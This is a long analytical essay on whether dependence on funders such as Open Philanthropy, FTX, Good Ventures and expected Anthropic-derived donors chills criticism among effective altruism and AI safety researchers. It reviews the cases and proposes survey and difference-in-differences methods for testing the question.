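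Cremer wrote in a later comment that she and Kemp had asked the scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to punish critics and had found the answers unconvincing. Her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. She thought Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while people lower in the hierarchy acted as though it wouldn't. If so, an analyst who studied only the funder's decisions would miss the chilling effect.

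The account is detailed testimony from one of the two people it happened to. Cremer withheld the scholars' names to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't ask them for their version. The account also gives no number for the people who sent thanks, only "many." If 15 people sent thanks and three of them would have signed their names to the criticism, v in that group would be 20%, but people who write to thank an author aren't a random sample. Not all of them said that funders were the reason.

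### The funders' replies

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the best-known figures in effective altruism, soon replied publicly. He had only skimmed the paper, but he was sorry that its authors had to worry about money, and he offered to fund or otherwise support detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. He invited people to send him suggestions, which he said he would try to consider by the end of January.

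Other grantmakers joined the discussion under *Democratising Risk*. One wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any decision he made. Another said that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said it was also interested in funding critiques of popular ideas.

A funder who punished critics would have had every reason to write the same things, so the replies are weak evidence of how funders behave. Their effect on fear is easier to test. If fear of losing money had been holding back criticism, some of it should have appeared after a credible offer to pay for it. Checking this would require knowing how many people wrote to MacAskill, how many of them depended on grants, and how many had already drafted something. He doesn't appear to have published those figures.

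Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. The most detailed critic wrote that it covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. For example, it claimed that the reasons for speeding up some technologies and slowing down others were unclear, but did not discuss the arguments for doing so. Cremer answered that the paper listed open questions, much like a research agenda, and that nobody expected the established literature to rebut every possible objection. A later commenter said that Emile Torres, who had publicly called longtermism incredibly dangerous, was originally a third author. Any reviewers who knew this may have been reacting partly to Torres.

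An analyst could test the objection about quality by giving the paper, and several orthodox papers from the same years, to academics outside the field who don't know who wrote them. If they rated it about as highly as the others, its quality wouldn't explain why reviewers tried to stop it. A low rating would explain harsh reviews, but not why the reviewers talked about money.

### "Doing EA Better" and the missing examples

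In January 2023, about ten people anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a long critique of effective altruism. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed two months earlier. The authors wrote that many people would agree with much of the post but had said nothing publicly because they would risk their careers, their access to the community and their chances of funding. They gave the same reasons for their own anonymity.

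A researcher who had written critically about the charity evaluator GiveWell doubted this. His own critique argued that effective altruists had spent most of their money badly, and people rewarded him because they liked the arguments. He asked for examples of major critiques, other than Cremer and Kemp's, that people had published under pseudonyms or suffered for writing.

The authors replied that he was a well-known researcher with fairly orthodox views, so others would accept his criticism more easily. They argued that fear keeps such critiques from appearing, "so of course there are few examples to point to". They offered their own post as an example, along with comments under it from people who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing funding.

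The critic found this circular, since anyone can publish anonymously and then cite the anonymity as proof that it was necessary. He also gave counterexamples, including a teenager who had criticised the movement's views on economic growth and been richly rewarded. But earlier in the discussion he had said that criticising diversity was "career suicide" and that even he might suffer personally for raising the counterarguments. The authors thought that was an overstatement, so each side believed that people were punished for sharing its own unpopular opinions but doubted that this happened to the other side.

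Chilling would produce few published examples, but so would a lack of anything to publish, so the shortage of examples favours neither side. The successes the critic cites are also weaker evidence than they look. None of the pieces he named attacked the funder that paid its author, and people who expected a bad reception may never have submitted theirs.

Unpublished drafts would be more informative, because they exist even when the writer was afraid to publish. An analyst could ask 200 researchers to list, in confidence, every critical piece they had started in the past three years, its target, and whether they had finished and published it. If they had published 60% of their drafts about other organisations but only 20% of those about their funders, the gap would support "Doing EA Better", particularly if the abandoned drafts were just as far advanced. If the 200 researchers had started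 only four pieces about funders and published three, that would count against the paper's explanation, since chilling should leave more abandoned work. Some frightened researchers never start a draft, so the method would still undercount them.

A researcher who doesn't dare publish a criticism could also create evidence for later by posting its hash now. A hash is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered a word. When the researcher no longer needs the funder's money, they can publish the text, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This would prove that the opinion dates from before they left, which is usually the hardest thing to establish about people who speak out after leaving a funded role.

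### What anonymous critics attack

If researchers hide their names because they fear funders, they should do so mostly when they criticise funders. In February 2023, someone who worked at an organisation with significant Open Philanthropy funding posted *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, about accounts that people set up for a few posts and then abandon. The employee's two main reasons for using one were funding and the possible existence of blacklists.

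In the post, the employee then questioned several of Open Philanthropy's grants by name. One was a $1.8 million grant to a fellowship programme that shared offices with the funder's staff. The funder made it soon after pausing most new commitments of that kind. The employee also objected to close personal relationships between grantmakers and grantees, and suspected that an inner circle could get money without proper applications. On the scoring scale, this criticism gets 3 for severity, 2 for venue, and 3 for specificity where readers could check the grant records. One would expect criticism on this subject from someone who feared this funder in particular.

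One of the employee's most specific claims, that Open Philanthropy bailed out a conference called Future Forum after it ran into debt, was wrong. The organiser replied under his own name with the dates on which funders had approved all three of the conference's grants, the last on 18 July 2022, more than two weeks before the event. A colleague confirmed that the conference had never been in debt, and the employee retracted the claim. The mistake doesn't make the employee's fear insincere, so an analyst should assess sincerity and accuracy separately.

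An analyst could find out what anonymous critics usually attack by taking a random sample of critical comments and recording the target of each and whether the writer gave a real name. One post can't show this. The figures below are invented.

| Target of the criticism | Real name | No real name | Share without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's likely funder | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Other organisations in the field | 160 | 40 | 20% |
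| Opinions about race or sex | 20 | 30 | 60% |

Critics in this sample are three times as likely to hide their names when they write about the funder as when they write about other organisations. But they hide their names just as often when they write about race and sex, where the reason may have nothing to do with a grantmaker. Nobody appears to have counted anonymous critics by who funds them. Anyone who tried would have to guess the funders, perhaps from what the critics say about their jobs, and allow for people who run several accounts. The forum's moderators once banned eight accounts that belonged to one user.

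*The Ethics of Posting* separates burner accounts from lasting pseudonyms, a distinction that would also help here. Someone who has used a pseudonym for five years has a reputation to lose, so they may be nearly as careful as a person writing under a real name. Someone using a burner has no such reputation at stake, so their posts are better evidence of what people would say without fear but are less reliable.

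### Other reasons to hide a name

*The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post from the same month, drew replies from people who used such accounts. One had started after a public controversy over old remarks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This user happily expressed the same opinions under their own name at a local effective altruism group, but worried about journalists looking for someone to call a eugenicist and about what a future search for their name would turn up. Another had a professional job outside the movement, where their reputation mattered. Both said things in private that they did not publish under their names, and neither blamed a funder for this.

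Fear of other users can be enough to keep someone anonymous. Under Cremer's post, one anonymous commenter attacked another for insinuating that a named researcher was bad at her job, then declined to give a real name for fear of getting the same treatment. Defenders of orthodox views can also appear to be hiding their identities. When an account with an unfamiliar name criticised *Democratising Risk*, another user found the apparent anonymity suspicious and hinted that a particular academic might be behind the account. The academic denied it, and the account's owner explained that the name was an ordinary nickname.

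People may also stay silent because they think criticism is useless. *How effective altruists ignored risk*, a forum discussion of an essay that Cremer wrote for Vox in 2023, mentions people who had contacted her because they felt unable to voice their doubts openly. One called the movement "a weird ideological cartel" in which disagreeing with the people in power was a waste of time. Someone who thinks this may keep quiet without expecting punishment. A funder's promise not to retaliate wouldn't change that person's behaviour, but evidence that the funder had acted on earlier criticism might.

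The reasons people give for anonymity aren't entirely reliable either. One commenter on burner accounts pointed out that fear of professional retaliation earns sympathy, while fear of funny looks seems cowardly, so people with either fear will tend to claim the first. People who discourage criticism may also misstate their reasons. A commenter on Cremer's post imagined a research director who thinks a junior colleague's paper is poor and, to avoid saying so, warns that it will endanger the organisation's funding. Talk of funders' displeasure could spread this way even if no funder was displeased. The commenter offered no evidence that anything like this had happened to Cremer, and the story angered at least one reader.

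Another commenter described how fear can also spread through an information cascade, in which a few people report retaliation, others post anonymously as a result, and the growing number of anonymous posts convinces more people that retaliation is common. "Doing EA Better" and both posts about burner accounts appeared within about a month, so they aren't three independent signs of fear. An analyst should ask each anonymous critic what they had personally seen or experienced before they read the other posts.

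### Evidence of a penalty

Some people gave reasons for being afraid. One commenter cited a proposal at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which it later scrapped, to score applicants to its conferences. The proposal reportedly gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change, and the highest to those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations. Another commenter had heard of someone losing an opportunity because their public writing showed they weren't a longtermist, but the only source was that person. Both examples concern people's causes and beliefs rather than criticism of a funder.

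However, a commenter who had criticised around a dozen of the movement's organisations, including Open Philanthropy, guessed that this had done him more good than harm. A manager at the research organisation Rethink Priorities said that the organisation ignored applicants' forum comments when hiring, and that several of the forum's most highly rated users worked there. Both reports come from people who had done well, and people who had not might have left the forum.

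Even a small chance of punishment can keep people quiet. The anonymous employee liked to think that Open Philanthropy had no blacklist, but wrote that even a 1–20% chance of one made it unwise to question a grant by email. If blacklisting would cost someone $100,000 in earnings, a 5% chance of it makes the expected cost of asking $5,000. Few people would pay that much to ask about a stranger's grant. Keeping quiet at those odds may be sensible, even if the funder has never punished anyone.

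To find out whether people are penalised for speaking out, an investigator would have to follow what happens to those who do. Li and Xing did this for stock analysts. Those who spoke in two tongues made less accurate forecasts about the companies concerned, yet they were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion the following year. For grantees, an investigator could compare how often critics and other grantees have their grants renewed, but this would take a large sample. If 80% of the quiet grantees and 60% of the critics had their grants renewed, the investigator would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few funders in this field are likely to have had 80 grantees who criticised them sharply by name, so the investigator would probably have to combine data from several funders over many years.

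## What changes when funding starts, stops or changes hands

A sudden change in who funds research can show within months whether researchers kept quiet out of fear or agreed with their funder, because people can start speaking freely sooner than they change their minds. Suppose the foundation behind Ana's nonprofit announces in March that it will close for good in June. If Ana and her colleagues had been holding back criticism to protect their grant, they no longer have a reason to, and some of that criticism should appear by the summer. If they agreed with the foundation, they will still agree with it in July. If years of its funding had sincerely changed their minds, their views should drift gradually as they settle into new jobs.

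New money should have the opposite effect. When a rich donor enters the field, critics who hope for a share may go quiet before the donor makes any grants, while people who agree with the donor carry on as before. If funding chills criticism, a group that moves from one funder to another should speak more mildly about the new funder and more harshly about the old one.

People may also react to the news of a funding change, so the analyst again needs a comparison group, this time of people who heard the news but had no money at stake. The figures below are invented.

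| Share who sharply criticised the foundation | Year before it closed | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Former grantees | 5% | 20% |
| Researchers who never had its money | 15% | 22% |

(20 − 5) − (22 − 15) = 8 percentage points

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It attributes seven points of the grantees' rise to news that annoyed everyone and leaves eight unexplained. Resentment could account for some of those eight, since people who lose a grant have something new to complain about. If the foundation dropped only some of its grantees, the analyst could also look at those it kept, who still have their grants but have just learned that the foundation drops people. If funding has a chilling effect, they should criticize less while the dropped grantees criticize more. Resentment would explain only the increase among the dropped grantees.

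### A purge in Shanghai

The political scientists Jiang and Yang used a sudden event in this way to detect insincere survey answers (*Lying or Believing?*, 2016). In September 2006, China's Communist Party dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular secretary in Shanghai, and accused him of corruption. Most foreign media described the case as a power struggle. A university team happened to be conducting a national survey at the time. It had interviewed 119 people in Shanghai when state television announced the dismissal, and it interviewed another 281 afterwards. Jiang and Yang compared the two groups' answers.

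They picked three questions that were close to tests of loyalty, such as whether "following the government can never be wrong". They picked three others that related to the affair but had no obviously loyal answer: how happy people were, whether the courts always side with the government on major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years. People who believed the official story should have been pleased that the party had caught a corrupt official, and more likely to say officials had gained most. People who saw a purge should have been unhappier and more cynical about the courts, but had no reason to change their views on corruption.

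After the announcement, loyal answers in Shanghai rose by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers normally vary) compared with other provinces. The index built from the indirect questions fell by more than half a standard deviation. Happiness and trust in the courts dropped sharply, and people were hardly more likely to name officials. If the party had persuaded people, both sets of answers should have moved in its favour.

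Jiang and Yang checked this result in several ways. In a later online test with 311 people, one group gave their own answers and another gave the answers they thought most people would give. The groups differed on the loyalty questions but not on the indirect ones, so people seem to shade their answers to the loyalty questions. Jiang and Yang also repeated the main calculation using each of the other survey days as the turning point, a check that Penney's Wikipedia study lacked. The gap between answers to the two kinds of question was widest on the first day after the announcement. After the purge, people also expressed more loyalty when the interviewer was older and so easier to mistake for an official.

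The comparison between state and private-sector employees is the most relevant to funders. Private-sector workers thought worse of the authorities after the purge and did not claim to support them more. State employees, whose jobs depended on those authorities, had one of the widest gaps between the support they stated and the support their indirect answers suggested. The rich and the well educated, who had more to lose and could more easily find the other version of events, also had some of the widest gaps.

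But happiness is an odd measure of political support, because a person can be unhappy about losing a local hero and still be sincerely impressed by the leaders who removed him. Jiang and Yang reasoned that such a person would want the state to run more industries and would be more hopeful about their own finances, but they found no significant rise in either. The subgroups are also small. About 23% of the Shanghai sample had been to college, so only about 28 of the 119 people interviewed before the purge are likely to have done so.

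A survey of AI safety researchers could copy the design. It could ask one question with a safe answer, such as "Does your main funder have the right priorities?", and two that are less obviously about the funder, such as "How easily could someone with an unpopular research idea get funding in this field?" and "Do you expect to be working in this field in three years?" If a funder suddenly dropped several grantees, and the remaining ones then praised its priorities more but answered the other two questions more pessimistically, they would be responding as the state employees in Shanghai did. The survey has to be running before such an event, because the earlier answers are needed for comparison.

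### The collapse of FTX

The field suddenly lost funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, collapsed too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that nonprofits had been counting on grants the fund had promised, and that some grants it had already paid were clawed back.

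When FTX collapsed, it lost the power to reward or punish its grantees, but they also learned that it had misused its customers' money. Their criticism after the collapse is therefore weak evidence that they had been silenced before it. A grantee who sincerely admired Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, in October could sincerely despise him by December. If 90% of grantees would condemn FTX after the collapse under the chilling explanation and 85% under agreement, a condemnation would favour chilling by a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06.

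The analyst should therefore set aside criticism of the fraud and count only criticism of what grantees could see earlier, such as how fast the Future Fund gave money away or how few large donors the field had. In 2024 one person recalled saying at the time that FTX and Open Philanthropy were not a varied enough set of funders. If a post from early 2022 contains this criticism, the person was a critic who spoke up. If only a private message does, they may have been a silent critic. If neither exists, the recollection may be hindsight.

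Silence after the collapse is also ambiguous, because grantees who might have had to return money had a good legal reason to say nothing. People whose promised grants never arrived didn't have that reason, so the two groups need separate counts.

What FTX's former grantees said about Open Philanthropy would be a better test, because Open Philanthropy did not commit the fraud. A nonprofit might have got 50% of its income from FTX, 30% from Open Philanthropy and 20% from small donors. When the FTX money disappeared, Open Philanthropy's share would have doubled to 60% of what was left, even if it paid no more than before. If dependence on a funder discourages criticism, the nonprofit's staff should then have become more careful about criticizing Open Philanthropy, compared with people who had relied on it all along. The collapse also made many people more suspicious of rich donors, but that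 should have affected both groups.

Dustin Moskovitz, a donor, wrote in 2024 that the arrival of FTX had felt like the start of a field with many donors, but that this hope ended when FTX collapsed.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, announced in mid-2024 that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which together received less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not expand into new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. The only sub-cause he named was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In the forum discussion that followed, a reader added the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and, less certainly, gene editing.

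Oliver Habryka argued in the same discussion that the new policy was more of a blacklist than a change of priorities. He thought it excluded a whole community, the rationalists who gather around LessWrong, when Open Philanthropy could have judged each project by its effect on the risk from AI. Moskovitz replied that he had no time to get to know everyone, and that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust people by default. He didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He wrote that a more precise approach had not worked, so he had drawn broad lines. His comments no longer show his name, but the people replying to him use it. Habryka accepted that the announcement was not a lie but thought it should have been clearer about how much the policy resembled a blacklist.

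If Habryka described the policy correctly, it excluded people for whom they associated with and which ideas they tolerated, not for criticising a funder. It could still have made researchers careful, because anyone who wanted a grant would have had a reason to avoid looking like a rationalist, even if they had no complaint about Good Ventures to suppress.

Just before making the concession quoted earlier, that his decisions had had a chilling effect, Moskovitz pointed out that many of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Habryka and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the matter. He based the concession on Habryka's account of how the staff felt, and added that he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it. "Chilling" may also mean something broader here than fear of speaking. Elsewhere in the discussion, Habryka used it for the discouragement of careful thought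 about neglected questions, which could happen even if everyone spoke freely.

The exchange also made the donor say less. Moskovitz wrote that he wouldn't explain particular decisions because each explanation gave people in the movement more to attack, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later called it a mistake to have spoken up at all, though he apologised for his frustration. When grantees know less about what a donor objects to, cautious ones may avoid subjects the donor wouldn't mind.

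Some commenters did not want to be identified. One, who said they liked keeping their account anonymous, reported hearing that Open Philanthropy had told its staff to drop certain areas instead of looking for other donors. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working with other donors in some of these areas and planned to look for them. However, many people criticised the decision under their own names, in a thread of more than 140 comments. An analyst could check those names against grant lists to see whether the critics were mainly people who had lost funding, still had it, or had never received any.

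### Funding that came back

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more proposals from right-of-centre AI policy groups, and a few smaller subjects such as futurism, case by case. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Researchers on digital minds therefore regained the prospect of money they had lost, but as far as the announcement showed, researchers on invertebrate welfare did not.

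| Sharp criticism of Good Ventures, if fear is the cause | Before mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to September 2025 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | Low | Higher | Low again |
| Invertebrate welfare researchers | Low | Higher | Still higher |

If both groups agreed with the foundation on most things, they would have complained about losing the money and said little else. The digital minds researchers would then have dropped that complaint in October 2025 because the foundation had dealt with it. The analyst should therefore count only criticism of matters other than the withdrawal, such as how Open Philanthropy treats applicants or which AI companies its donor has invested in. If fear kept the researchers quiet, this criticism should also rise when funding stops and fall when it resumes.

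Animal welfare researchers are not AI safety researchers, but they depended on the same donor and read the same forum. A more serious problem is that both groups are small and may have hoped all along that Good Ventures would restore the funding, which would have given them a reason to stay polite.

### Habryka's criticism as his own funding changed

Habryka is the critic whose funding changed most visibly. By the time of the 2024 discussion, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all the work of his nonprofit, Lightcone, except LessWrong. He told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He gave much the same judgement in the later podcast discussion, scored above. In his fundraising appeal for 2026, he told donors that most large funders could not support Lightcone, and that it would probably shut down if it raised less than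 $1.4 million.

Both judgements score 3 for severity, so he was as harsh in 2024, when he may still have had LessWrong's grant to lose, as he was later. This is some evidence that fear of losing funding didn't soften his criticism, but it is limited because he already believed that his community was on a blacklist and can't have expected much more money.

To compare this with the time when his funding looked secure, an analyst would have to score what Habryka wrote before the cuts. One of his later complaints is especially useful here because he knew about the problem while he was still being funded. In 2024 he wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him over several years from working on projects meant to bring in other donors. If he complained publicly at the time, he didn't need to lose the money before he would criticize the funder. If he complained only in private, it looks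 more like he held back to protect his funding, although he may have wanted to give the funder time to change.

In July 2026 the money began to move in the other direction, when Habryka launched his grantmaking platform with about $5 million expected from Moskovitz. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Moskovitz would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, so about half of the total depended on his judgment of that round. The platform charges a fee of up to 3%, or at most $150,000 on the first $5 million. That is small compared with the roughly $2 million Lightcone needed for the year, but a prominent donor also attracts other donors.

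The platform might make applicants less dependent on any one donor. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away. If Jaan Tallinn brings $10 million, Moskovitz brings $5 million, and both want a project to receive $150,000, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz drops the project, Tallinn can cover the rest, and no donor can block another's grant. A project that Moskovitz dropped for criticising him would therefore lose less money than its funding records suggest, as long as another donor liked it as much as he did.

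Evaluators, who recommend grants on the platform, can choose which donors see their assessments. If dated records showed that they hid harsh remarks about a donor's favourite project from that donor more often than equally harsh remarks about other projects, this would be good evidence of caution. The platform would have to release those records without naming anyone.

The test suggested earlier, of whether Habryka has softened towards Moskovitz since July 2026, needs a sample of his earlier views. A podcast conversation that Chen recorded with Habryka while he was still planning the platform can provide one, because they discussed "hot takes on different funders". An analyst should score the recording rather than the AI-edited transcript, which Chen warns sometimes distorts what a speaker meant. If Habryka has softened, he might be protecting the platform, or working with Moskovitz might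 have improved his opinion of him.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 may change the field's funding more than any of these events. KQED reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' giving pledge at $112 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Researchers therefore know roughly when a lot of money may arrive, but not who will get it.

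Nobody can count on the pledged money, either. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported in October that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that the fund, the pledge and a match of up to 3 to 1 on employees' gifts all depend on the share price. A nonprofit hoping for a gift from donors who can change their minds at any time has more reason to be careful than a grantee with a signed contract.

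The new donors are also the researchers' friends and former colleagues. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that wise new donors will fear losing normal friendships and conversations as soon as they start looking for places to give. Mowshowitz, an evaluator on the platform, also worries that his own judgement will be affected, though he says four rounds of similar work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not harm it. His warning applies to private talk as well as public statements. If friends start flattering a donor at dinner, their private remarks become a worse guide to what they think.

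Nonprofits have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their employees, so an analyst can compare them. METR told Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees when Transformer's article appeared in March 2026. If hope of money softens criticism of Anthropic, it should do so most at organisations that can take the money and expect to get some. MIRI may differ from the other two because Transformer thinks it is unlikely to receive much.

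A nonprofit that turns down money from an AI company's executives probably already cared more about independence, so a difference in tone between METR and Epoch AI would be weak evidence that funding affects what they publish. A change in that difference after spring 2027 would be better evidence.

### What the predictions for 2031 would test

Soon after Transformer's article, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this money could weaken the organisations meant to oversee Anthropic even if every donor and recipient acted sincerely. The writer made three predictions for the following five years, so they come due in early 2031:

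- Money derived from Anthropic's shares will make up a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, put at more than 40%.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it gets substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

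The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold is not very demanding. Manifund expects the field's listed funders to give $1,852 million in 2026. If they gave the same every year, Anthropic money would reach 40% of the total at

1,852 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ $1,235 million a year

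That is about 1.1% of the founders' $112 billion. The count will also need a rule for early investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. The thresholds overlap, so if Anthropic money supplied 45% and donors outside the industry 55%, the first prediction would be right, but half of the condition for admitting error would also be met.

All three predictions are about where the money goes, so they mostly test whether donors choose groups that already agree with them. All three could come true if Anthropic's staff gave generously to groups that favour voluntary testing and nothing to groups that want binding limits, even if every researcher in both kinds of group said exactly what they thought. The second prediction would fail if the donors supported both kinds of group equally, even if their money led every recipient to stop criticising Anthropic.

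Chilling could even produce evidence against the second prediction. A group that called for binding limits in 2025 might drop the demand in 2027 and then receive a large gift from Anthropic employees. It would still be classed among the groups that recommended limits because of its earlier publications, so its growth would make the prediction look wrong. The prediction about METR has a similar problem. METR may grow slowly because it turns the money down, which would be a sign of independence.

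The predictions are still useful because a field can lose critics through selection alone. To study silence as well, someone would need to record both what each organisation says about Anthropic and what funding it receives.

### What to record before spring 2027

Analysts can collect much of the public record later, as long as someone archives it, but they have to record researchers' hopes and private opinions now. By 2028, a researcher who has received a large gift from Anthropic employees may not remember, or may not want to remember, what they thought of the company in 2026.

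| Record now | What it will help to show later |
|---|---|
| Dated copies of each organisation's statements on Anthropic, OpenAI and binding limits | Whether it softened its position, and towards which company |
| Its rules on gifts from AI companies and their staff | Whether it could have taken the money |
| A confidential estimate of how likely it is to get such a gift | Whether criticism fell most where hopes were highest |
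| An anonymous survey with both loyal-sounding and indirect questions | Whether researchers changed their minds or only their words |
| Hashes of unpublished criticism | Whether later critics held their views before the money arrived |

The survey should question the same people each time. If it reaches different people each time, a difference-in-differences estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, assuming 200 researchers who can receive the money, 200 who can't, and about a fifth of each group critical. Surveying the same people could cut that to about 6 points if most of them keep the same opinion between surveys. Respondents could stay anonymous by choosing a private code and entering it each time.

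Even a survey carried out this month would come too late to be a clean baseline. Transformer reports that people in the movement were already discussing a possible Anthropic listing, and the donations it might bring, in early December 2025. Some researchers may have started being more careful about what they said then. The "before" period for public statements should therefore end in November 2025, a year before Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. For private opinions before that date, an analyst would have to rely on old emails, unpublished drafts and any surveys from the time.
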